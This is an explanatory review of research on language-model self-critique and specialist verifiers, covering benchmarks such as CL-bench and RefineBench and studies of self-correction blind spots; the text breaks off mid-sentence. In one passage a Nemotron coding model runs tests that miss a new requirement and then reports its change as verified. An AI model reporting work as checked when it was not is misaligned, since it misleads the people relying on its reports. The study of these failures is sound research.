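# Why general self-critique misses specific kinds of failure in language model answers, and what specialist verifiers add

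## Self-critique, verifiers and answers judged on many requirements

In self-critique, also called self-reflection, a large language model writes a draft, is prompted to look for errors in it, and then revises it. This often catches broad mistakes but may miss faults specific to one kind of task. For example, a procedure may look sensible but break a gate condition, which must hold before a step can begin. A report on experimental data may state the correct trend but omit a comparison that the task required. An answer based on a rulebook may reach the right conclusion by applying the wrong exception.

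*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses these three examples to illustrate why a general request to reflect is not enough. It does not count how often each occurs, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires being clear about which kind of check is being tested and marking answers in a way that reveals a single missed condition.

### The loop of draft, critique and revision

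Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, is the early form of the self-critique loop and still a common baseline. The model generates an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The same model does every step, with a different prompt for each, and the cycle can repeat. When Jin and colleagues used Self-Refine as a comparison, they ran one round and put no limit on what the revision could change. Without such a limit, a model that rewrites a whole answer to fix one sentence may spoil another that was right. A revision that breaks a requirement the draft had met is called a regression.

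Later methods changed parts of the loop. Reflexion, also from 2023, has the model write reflections on one attempt and keep them as memory for the next. Chain-of-Verification makes writing, verifying and final rewriting separate steps. CRITIC lets the model use tools while it criticises.

Feedback from tools, such as an error message from running the code or a search result, gives a model information it lacked when it wrote its draft, as does a remark from a user who knows the subject. A model working alone has only the question, any material supplied with it, the draft and its own training. If it rereads a program that has a bug and judges it correct, that judgment comes from the same source as the bug. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* is a 2024 paper on this problem by Jie Huang and colleagues.

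The two are hard to separate when the prompt already contains everything the answer needs. For example, a draft might overlook one rule in the middle of a long operating manual included in the prompt. The model can fix that mistake without outside facts if it rereads the relevant part of the manual. A person who writes "check every gate condition" into the critique prompt also contributes something, by telling the model where to look.

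### Generic critiques, closed checks and specialist verifiers

A generic critique, such as "Check your answer for mistakes," is a request to find errors of any kind, with no particular requirement named. A closed check is a yes-or-no question about one named requirement or fact, such as "Does the answer state the units of each column?" A specialist verifier is a check written for one kind of task or fault.

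A specialist verifier can tell the model what kinds of requirement to check without naming the specific ones. The procedure checker in ContextGuard, for example, is a prompt that lists what to examine: step order, hand-offs between agents, gate conditions, timing, logging and safety rules. This is much narrower than "look for errors", but the model still has to find the actual gates in the material for the task. A closed check would name the gate, so its author would already have found the requirement, which is often the hard part of the work.

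Specialists come in several forms:

- **A separate prompt.** A model receives the task material and the draft, with an instruction to check one aspect only. The format checker of Jin and colleagues works this way and returns two lists, the requirements that the draft satisfies and those that it violates.
- **Criteria inside a general review.** The ordinary critique prompt gains a few lines on what to watch for in this kind of task. Jin and colleagues chose this for rule systems and for data analysis, where they judged the errors to be too bound up with the reasoning for a detached checker. It also saves a call to the model.
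- **A program.** Code can confirm that a file parses, that a summary stays under 150 words, or that step four follows step three. It gives the same verdict every time. Its reach ends where people can no longer write the requirement as code, and whether a legal exception applies to a set of facts usually lies beyond that point.
- **A trained model.** Developers train a network on examples of sound and faulty answers until it can give a verdict or a score. It can pick up faults that resist a written definition, and it inherits the gaps in its examples.

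ContextGuard uses prompts throughout, so its results bear on separate prompts and added criteria, and leave programs and trained verifiers untouched.

### CL-bench

Much of the evidence on task-specific faults comes from one benchmark, CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released in February. It tests what they call context learning, the ability to learn new knowledge from the prompt and apply it. It has 500 contexts, each a body of material such as a manual, a rulebook or a table of measurements. The 1,899 tasks based on these contexts have about 31,600 requirements, with an average of 16.6 per task and a maximum of 114. Inputs average 10,400 tokens (word fragments), with a maximum of 65,000.

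Domain experts wrote the contexts so that a model could not answer from memory. They invented material, altered real material, or used niche and very recent sources, and each context with its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The precaution worked. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1, then the strongest OpenAI model tested, solved 0.9% of them.

| Category | Typical context | Contexts | Tasks | Requirements per task | GPT-5.1, February 2026 |
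|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | The law of a fictional country, a new financial instrument | 190 | 663 | 16.7 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | Game rules, an invented programming syntax, a technical standard | 140 | 566 | 14.6 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Product manuals, operating workflows | 100 | 471 | 20.1 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, observations, simulated environments | 70 | 199 | 13.7 | 18.1% |

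Answers fail by breaking gate conditions in procedural tasks, omitting comparisons in empirical tasks, and misapplying exceptions in rule-system tasks. Empirical tasks have the fewest requirements on average but the lowest score, so the number of requirements only partly explains how hard a task is. Empirical tasks also have the longest inputs, and the model has to work out a pattern from data, while the other categories mostly give it the rule.

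One empirical task gives the model a table of times and positions for an electron moving in a helix through a magnetic field. The user asks at what angle the electron entered the field, to three significant figures. Standing instructions tell the model, among other things, to justify its values briefly and to set equations in a particular notation. GPT-5.2 took the first time step, found a speed of 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it, and computed

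$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{4.54\times10^{6}}{8.91\times10^{6}}\right) \approx 27.0^\circ .$$

That angle is correct, but Dou and colleagues fault the answer on two of the task's 13 requirements. It assumed that the field points along the z-axis without giving the reason, which is that the z-coordinate grows almost in proportion to time. It also never stated that the columns are in seconds and metres, although it gave speeds in metres per second. A physics teacher might take off a mark for these omissions, but the answer scores zero on CL-bench.

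Both faults are omissions rather than errors of commission, where the answer states or does something wrong. An open-ended search for errors has little to find here, because every number in the answer is right.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such requirements are fair or merely reflect the private tastes of whoever wrote the list. It classed 22.6% of them as content requirements, which concern what an answer states, and 55.4% as behavioural requirements, which concern its format, its order, the checks it must perform and the labels it must use. The rest were ambiguous. Of the behavioural requirements, 95.5% had a traceable basis in the task material, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's question alone. A model can therefore find most of these requirements in the task material, but it will miss them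 if it attends mainly to the question.

### Strict scoring

CL-bench gives no partial credit. Write $z_{ij}$ for the outcome of requirement $j$ on task $i$, with 1 for met and 0 for missed, and let the task have $m_i$ requirements. The score of the task is the product

$$s_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} z_{ij},$$

which equals 1 only if every factor does. The solving rate is the average of $s_i$ over all tasks. The same rule governs the chart in Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a page on which that research group tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard.

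The probability of meeting every requirement falls quickly as the number of requirements grows. If a task has 17 requirements, which is close to the average, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model solves the task with probability $0.95^{17}$, or about 42%. At 99% per requirement, the probability is 84%.

Grading errors also compound across requirements. Dou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge every answer, and reported more than 90% agreement with two other judge models and more than 90% accuracy in a human audit of 100 graded answers. A judge that wrongly failed just 1% of the requirements an answer had met would still reject about one in six answers that met all 17 of their requirements. Jin and colleagues used a smaller model that graded one requirement at a time. They found that repeated votes on the same requirement agreed 88.29% of the time,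 and settled on a majority of three votes. Because the two papers graded answers differently, their solving rates are not directly comparable.

In the February 2026 paper, ten models averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, scored 23.7%. More reasoning helped only a little, since the same model scored 21.2% at low effort. In July, Zhong and colleagues raised the top score to 28.14%, again with GPT-5.1, using a method in which the model first lists the requirements it finds in the context, then checks and repairs its draft against them. Without the method, their GPT-5.1 scored 22.55%. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. Its own experiments used newer models, including GPT-6-Luna and Grok 4.7, on CL-bench Life, a sister benchmark of 405 everyday tasks. The 28% result is a poor guide to how the newest models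 would score on CL-bench, because it came from an older model using the requirement-checking method.

The July figures also show that real behaviour is far from the 42% example. Unaided, GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of single requirements. If it met them independently, it would solve a 17-requirement task about 1% of the time. Tasks with short lists would raise the overall rate somewhat, but hardly to the observed 22.55%. Misses must therefore cluster, with the model getting some tasks entirely right and missing several requirements on others. Even so, many answers fail by only a few requirements. Zhong and colleagues counted 281 tasks that failed by exactly one, roughly a fifth of all failures, and in three quarters of these 281 the missed requirement concerned behaviour, not content. Weaker models show a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, failed 1,716 of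 the 1,899 tasks but missed at most three requirements in 810 of those failures.

When an answer passes only if it meets every requirement, revising a draft that misses one helps only if the revision fixes that failure and leaves everything else intact. Suppose a draft meets 16 of 17 requirements, and a revision is certain to fix the last but has an independent 2% chance of breaking each of the others. The revised answer passes with probability $0.98^{16}$, about 72%. If a false alarm in the critique leads to a revision of a draft that already met all 17, the same 2% risk per requirement makes the revised answer fail about 29% of the time.

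## What a model finds when it is asked only to look for errors

Suppose the model that worked out the electron's angle gets its answer back with the request "Check your answer for mistakes." One of the answer's two faults was that it never gave the units of the columns. To correct that fault, the model has to do four things:

1. Think of the requirement. The model must consider whether the answer ought to state the units.
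2. Judge it correctly. The answer gives speeds in metres per second, and a hasty reader might take that as enough.
3. Repair the fault. The revision must state the right units for the right columns.
4. Leave the rest intact. The angle, the working and the notation must stay as they were.

If a model checks for a missed requirement 80% of the time, judges it correctly in 80% of those checks, and then repairs it in 80% of those cases, it corrects only about half of these faults. This estimate doesn't count any damage the repairs do to the rest of the answer.

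The breakdown is a way to organise the evidence, and a model need not follow its steps in order. A model can also correct an error by rewriting the answer, without having noticed the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models and found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many errors it had not detected. Comparing scores before and after revision therefore reveals little about which step failed, and experiments that do one of the steps for the model reveal more.

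### Judging an answer and keeping it if it is right

Doubts about open requests date from the 2023 preprint of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues. They had models review an answer, report any problems and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo, and all three lowered its accuracy.

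Earlier papers had reported gains from self-critique, but Huang and colleagues traced several of these to information that a model would not normally have. Some researchers had stopped the revision loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so the model didn't have to judge its own answers and right answers were never revised. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. In a constrained writing task taken from the Self-Refine paper, the critique prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put a fuller description into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

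A strong model can lose by revising even if it repairs errors far more readily than it makes them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision puts right (the recovery rate), and $H$ the share of right answers that revision spoils (the harm rate). Revision then changes accuracy by

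$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H ,$$

which is positive only if $R/H$ exceeds $A/(1-A)$. Llama-3.1-70B answered about 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly at the first attempt, so it needed a recovery rate more than eight times its harm rate. It recovered 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about six and a half. In numbers of questions, it gained 122 and lost 159.

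Zhang ran the same comparison on 29 models with downloadable weights. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The outcome depended heavily on the model and the task, and some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points on school maths, even though its revisions spoiled 19.1% of the answers it had first got right. On the reading questions, prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer did more harm than good.

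The school maths problems in these tests have in effect one requirement, the right number, and the question asks for it. The model doesn't have to work out what to check, so a bad result must come from misjudging the answer or from failing to repair a wrong answer or keep a right one. Long answers with many requirements need a different kind of test, because the model may also overlook a requirement.

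### Checklists the model cannot see

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on such answers. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including humanities essays set by South Korean universities, California Bar Exam questions, and mathematics and statistics. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no items, and the scoring is strict, as on CL-bench.

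The prompt asked the model to refine its answer without specifying what to fix, and to stop if it thought there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". Over five turns, counting the first answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, the highest score of any model, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Twenty of the 34 models scored lower at the end than at the start, and none gained more than 2.6 points. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders in 90 of 100 sampled judgments, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence that the answers got better or worse.

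Lee and colleagues then gave the models more help. In one condition, the model saw the whole checklist but not which items its answer had failed. In another, after each turn it received the items it had just failed, phrased as instructions.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth turn | Llama-3.1-70B, fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| An open request to refine | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The full checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
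| The items it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |
| *First answer, for comparison* | *29.5%* | *4.7%* |

Gemini gained 44.5 points when given the checklist and about 19 more when told which items it had failed. The remaining 5 points or so were lost to failed repairs and new errors introduced during revision. On these figures, the main obstacle for a strong model is lacking a list of what to look for, followed by misjudging its own answer. Llama still fell 30 points short when told exactly what was wrong, so a weaker model also has real trouble making the repairs.

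The 44.5 points probably overstate the value of a simple reminder. Lee and colleagues built most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution. The checklist for one probability problem mentions the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which the reference answer relies on. A model that had not thought of the lemma gets a hint about how to solve the problem as well as how the answer will be marked. On CL-bench, by contrast, most requirements are based on material the model already has, so a reminder would add less new information.

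Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is less open to this objection. They gave the models feedback on only half of the checklist. The models fixed the items it named but continued to struggle with the rest. If the problem were simply careless rereading, a list of real faults should have made the revisions more careful throughout, not only on the named items.

Further turns did not make up for this. The models could stop whenever they found nothing left to improve, and on average they stopped between the third and fourth turns, when most of their answers were still failing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning on its second turn than on its first. By its third turn on a puzzle about balls thrown into boxes, it was checking whether its solution was consistent and well presented, and it concluded that the solution needed no substantive change.

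Gemini's strict score rose by 1.8 points, but the share of checklist items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Its revisions completed some answers that had been close to passing and lost items in others. GPT-4.1's strict score fell from 23.4% to 21.8% of problems, and its share of items met fell from 67.9% to 64.2%.

Law is an exception to this poor record, which suggests that an open request can help. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. With 142 law problems, that is only about eleven more passes for Claude and seven for Gemini, but both gains are well above either model's overall change. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. Bar exam essays follow a familiar pattern, and perhaps a model that looks again can guess which issues the examiners expect. But GPT-5 presumably knows the pattern too, and it refined poorly in law while doing well in mathematics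 and statistics.

### Second attempts under stated rules

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models explicit rules, whereas the RefineBench models had to guess at the checklist. They asked the models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing one.

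The model had to write four items in each of 64 sessions. In half the sessions it had to invent them, and in the other half it could adapt trick questions from elsewhere. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts (23.0%) were valid. The model then explained why each failed item had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. This raised the average pass rate to 44.1%. The rate rose from 17.2% to 28.1% for invented items and from 28.9% to 60.2% for adapted ones.

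The pass rate nearly doubled, but it could not have fallen, because three judge models picked out the failed items and the valid ones stayed unchanged. The model only had to work out which rule it had broken and write something that followed it, without having to find the failed items or preserve the valid ones itself.

There is little sign that reflection helped much. Retrying without advice did about as well as two of the three styles of reflection. The third, written explanations, did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. Among retries that failed, 85.4% failed for the same kind of reason as before. Chance alone would have produced 74.7%, because a few kinds of fault were very common, so the excess is real but modest. The labels are also imperfect, since the judge models and human coders agreed only moderately.

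In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially. It mentioned the ban on existing test items in its reasoning but wrongly decided that the riddle was not one. On its second attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again.

A second attempt can also raise a score by putting the answer in a form the grading program can read. A program that grades short answers must first find the answer in the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if it can't. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in the answer itself from changes in whether the program could read it. In 12 pairings of model and task where unreadable first answers were common, readability accounted for more of the change than content did. In five tests on two much larger models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points after revision, and none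 of the rise came from cases in which both answers were readable. Reported gains on short-answer tasks need this check before anyone attributes them to a model finding its errors.

### Problems that list their own requirements

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence in favour of self-correction. It compares five models on logic problems, reasoning puzzles, expert questions and word games. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the solver has to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses in a list hold. One clause might be "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true".

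On 234 of these problems, self-correction removed an average of 65.66% of the errors in the first answers, though the average calculated from the five models' separate scores is nearer 68.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.64% to 93.59%, and that of Mistral Large, the weakest at the start, rose from 34.62% to 64.96%. Revision turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems for any model. Mistral had this highest rate, and because it started with few right answers, the 2.1% amounts to about 6% of them.

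This result can be reconciled with RefineBench, where four rounds of revision achieved almost nothing, because the tasks differ. A satisfiability problem is scored as strictly as a bar exam essay, but it states every requirement in full, so the model does not have to think of any. Judging each requirement involves looking at only a few variables. The revision prompt also instructs the model to check the clauses one by one and gives the rule for deciding whether a clause holds. The model therefore runs a series of closed checks itself, although nobody tells it the results. If a change fixes one clause but breaks another, the same check can catch it.

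The two sets of results are therefore compatible. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini the checklist, the model was in roughly the position a satisfiability solver is in from the start, and it improved by a similar amount.

A general critique can still work, at least where a puzzle has one definite answer. Stav and colleagues also tested models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. They used a fairly general critique prompt to check whether the reasoning was consistent, whether the answer dealt with the exact question and whether it contained a demonstrable mistake. On the puzzles without multiple-choice options, DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 35.34% to 46.99%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 80.88% to 82.30%.

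Stav and colleagues had two judge models rate 23 types of puzzle by how easy it is to verify an answer, to see how the puzzles that gained differed from those that did not. The types that were easier to verify tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Movie recommendations scored 8 out of 100 for ease of verification and lost 4.3 points. But the relation is loose, and bracket-matching puzzles, which scored highest at 83, gained only 3.1 points. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, scored 36 and gained the most, 16.2 points. A zebra puzzle does at least include all its clues, though checking an answer against them takes some work. Puzzles that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54.

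Revision was riskier outside satisfiability problems. On the multiple-choice puzzles, it changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in nearly 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, summaries or code, where readers most often leave their requirements unstated.

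### Which steps still fail in newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so their RefineBench scores are a poor guide to current models. Of the four steps, the best newer models look strongest at repair. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested repair alone by having a program report every remaining violation after each draft. The tasks were short texts with mechanical rules, such as an exact word count or a required word in a given position. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 92.8%, and Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested, in 17.4%.

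*CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools under complex constraints, also used a program to give detailed feedback on each violation. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, and every other model corrected less than 60%. Part of the gap between the two benchmarks may be due to progress, since Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 5, but counting words is also much simpler than reordering a chain of tool calls.

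Models have improved more at repairing errors than at leaving the rest of a text intact. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers and had models act as peer reviewer, list each paragraph's main weaknesses and revise it to address them. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the original claims, GPT-5.6 Sol had retracted 18.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the three retracted more than 0.6%.

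Two doctoral students compared a set of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims. However, most of the qualifications it added were redundant. The model was given only the paragraph, so it had no information about which claims the rest of the paper supported. Asking a model to list weaknesses will usually produce some, whether or not there are any, and the models differ greatly in how heavily they then rewrite the text.

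*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) sorts 30 coding failures by an earlier version of that Nvidia model, before a further round of training. In 13, the model had dropped or misread a requirement that the task stated or clearly implied. In 8, it had checked its work, but the checks missed the error. In 5, it had broken something that was supposed to keep working, and the other 4 failed for other reasons. The sample is small, but missed requirements were the most common failure. In one case, the model ran the existing tests and the standard code-checking tools, neither of which covered the new requirement, and reported its change as verified.

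Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found much the same on a larger scale. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on finite element programs, which calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. Even so, the agents submitted incorrect code in 249 runs. In 73.1% of these runs the agent's tests covered too little of the task, in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. A wrong program can pass generic checks. For instance, the forces in a simulated beam may balance even though the program has the wrong stiffness. Hamdi and colleagues analysed only failed runs, so the figures do not show how often an agent relied on generic checks and still got the right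 result.

In a separate part of their experiment, each model received the name and description of a test and had to write one that accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones. The best program writer got 87.1% of its programs right but only 49.9% of its tests. The best test writer reached 82.6%. Even a model that was told what to check and could do the calculation could not always tell a correct program from a faulty one.

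## Whether a different reviewer or a more specific question makes the difference

A specialist verifier often differs from ordinary self-critique in two ways. The reviewer is another model, or the same model in a fresh session, and it gets a narrower question. When it finds a fault that self-critique missed, either change could be the reason.

A model may overlook faults in its own answer because it treats what it has written as settled, or because it repeats the same faulty reasoning when it reviews. If so, a different reviewer should find more faults even with an open-ended request, and a more specific question should do little to help the model that wrote the answer. Alternatively, reviewers may rarely think of a requirement that nobody has mentioned. In that case, a different reviewer would overlook the missing units in the electron answer as easily as the original model did, and the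 original model would find them once asked about units. RefineBench scores jumped when models saw the criteria, which suggests that the question matters, but the reviewer stayed the same throughout, so the result can't show whether the reviewer matters too.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model treats an error differently when the model appears to have written it. He took questions with wrong answers and put the same wrong text either in the user's message, for the model to reply to, or at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue. Neither version asked the model to check anything.

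The easiest of the three sets has 286 trivial items, such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3. Another has 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and the last has 448 harder solutions with genuine errors by language models. Let $a_{\text{own}}$ be the share of items on which a model still reaches the right answer when the error stands in its own reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ the share when it stands in the user's message. The blind spot is

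$$B = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}} .$$

A value of 0 means the placement makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never corrects an error in its own reply, although it corrects some of the same errors when they come from a user. The average across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

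| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In its own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

*Share of items on which the models reached the right answer, averaged over the 14 models.*

"Wait" gives no hint of where the error is or what the right answer would be. If a model then corrects the error, it must already have been able to correct it but lacked a prompt to do so. Training data is a likely reason that models don't make these corrections unprompted. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning a small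 Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets cut its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

Adding "Wait" does not seem to work by making the model treat its own words as someone else's. Tsui found a pattern in two models' internal activations that distinguishes errors in a user's message from errors in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the user's side raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, so the apparent source of the text matters. But adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction.

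The speaker and the position in the conversation change together in this experiment, as Tsui acknowledges, which limits it as evidence about reviewers. A model responding to a user's error is starting a new reply, where a correction comes naturally, while a model facing its own error is in the middle of an answer. Every item also contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

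Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors a model makes by itself. Tsui showed three small models their own natural errors as if they came from a user, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore rarely helped, though some of the uncorrected errors were probably beyond what these models knew.

A request for self-critique already prompts the model to look again, much as "Wait" does. The blind spot therefore explains well why models don't correct themselves unprompted, but it is a weaker explanation of the errors they still miss when asked to check.

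### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the effect from how errors spread as a model writes. They represent the model's internal state after token $t$ by a vector $h_t$, and multiply together the effects of each state on the next:

$$F_T = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1 ,$$

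where the matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in $h_{t-1}$ alters $h_t$.

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Small disturbances die away under repeated application of $F_T$ if $\rho$ is below 1, but some grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because its own error then grows until its later predictions agree with the error. By contrast, a user's error enters as fixed text, which the model can judge from outside.

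The argument assumes that the effect of one state on the next has an upper limit, that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth correction, and that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue. A result about reinforcement learning also assumes that each training update is limited in size.

The assumption about states does not describe a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's state for the same token, and later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. The contrast between the two kinds of error doesn't match Tsui's experiment either, because he wrote both the user's error and the model's "own" error into the text.

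The explanation of "Wait" has a separate problem. Petrova and Vejsiu measure the relative size of the change that a word makes to the model's state, call it $\kappa$, and conclude that the word triggers correction when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} .$$

Their proof derives the opposite inequality and then reverses it. They locate the blind spot at $\rho \geq 1$, but the threshold there is zero or negative, so any word would pass, and they call it vacuous in that range. They show "Wait" passing the test at $\rho = 0.95$, where their theorem implies there is no blind spot.

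Petrova and Vejsiu also report inconsistent measurements. They give an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models, but their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Training data, for which Tsui gives evidence, remains the better explanation.

### Checking one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) kept the verifier's question general and varied which model's answers it checked. The study, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Beyond Solving*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and school maths to specialist knowledge. The verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the verifier itself, another model in its family, or a model in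 a different family.

Lu and colleagues measured how much a verifier would help if the first model kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one. Let $A$ be the first model's accuracy, $t$ the share of its right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the original accuracy:

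$$G = \frac{A\,t}{A\,t + (1-A)\,f} - A .$$

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model in a different family. Models that were more accurate at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly better at rejecting wrong answers from other families. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

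These results are good evidence that the reviewer matters, but they probably overstate the importance of authorship. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones adds 25 points to a model with 50% accuracy, but only about 6 points to a model with 90%. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to catch, while many of the other models it checks are weaker and make more. And if a model can't solve a problem, it often can't judge an answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. A different reviewer that can solve the problem has an advantage in knowledge as well as in independence.

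Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from reviewing their own answers partly because they have already checked them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Verifiers helped most in logic and mathematics, and less with factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking an obscure fact requires knowing it.

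A stronger outside model can still be an unreliable reviewer. Kim's study *SIEVE*, from the ICML 2026 conference, tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on school maths and short programming tasks. It compared no check, a naive self-check, a check by the same model in a separate reviewer role, and a check by Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

On school maths, the naive self-check did not raise any model's accuracy. It lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 15.5 points, while the smaller losses for some other models were within the margin of error. Self-checking appeared to improve some Gemma models' results on programming, but those gains were also too uncertain to confirm. Kim's main findings do not cover the separate reviewer role specifically, so they do not show whether changing the role alone helps.

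Using the same prompt throughout, Gemini wrongly rejected between 0% and 14.4% of correct maths answers, depending on which model had written them. It also accepted up to 89.5% of one Gemma model's wrong answers. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so Gemini may not have been a fully independent reviewer, though Kim did not test that explanation.

### Changing the reviewer and the question separately

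An experiment that separates the two explanations needs four kinds of review of the same drafts:

| | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| **The model that wrote the draft** | Ordinary self-critique | The author checks for a named fault |
| **A different model** | An open outside review | An outside specialist check |

Detection should improve from the top row to the bottom if the main obstacle is authorship, and from left to right if it is not knowing what to look for. The two obstacles could also interact. For example, a narrow question might leave less room for bias, so changing the reviewer would help only with a general question.

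Using a stronger model as the outsider would spoil the comparison, because its ability could explain the result. The remedy is to have two models, X and Y, each review both sets of drafts. Let $D_{rw}$ be the share of faults that reviewer $r$ finds in drafts by writer $w$. The advantage of being an outsider is then

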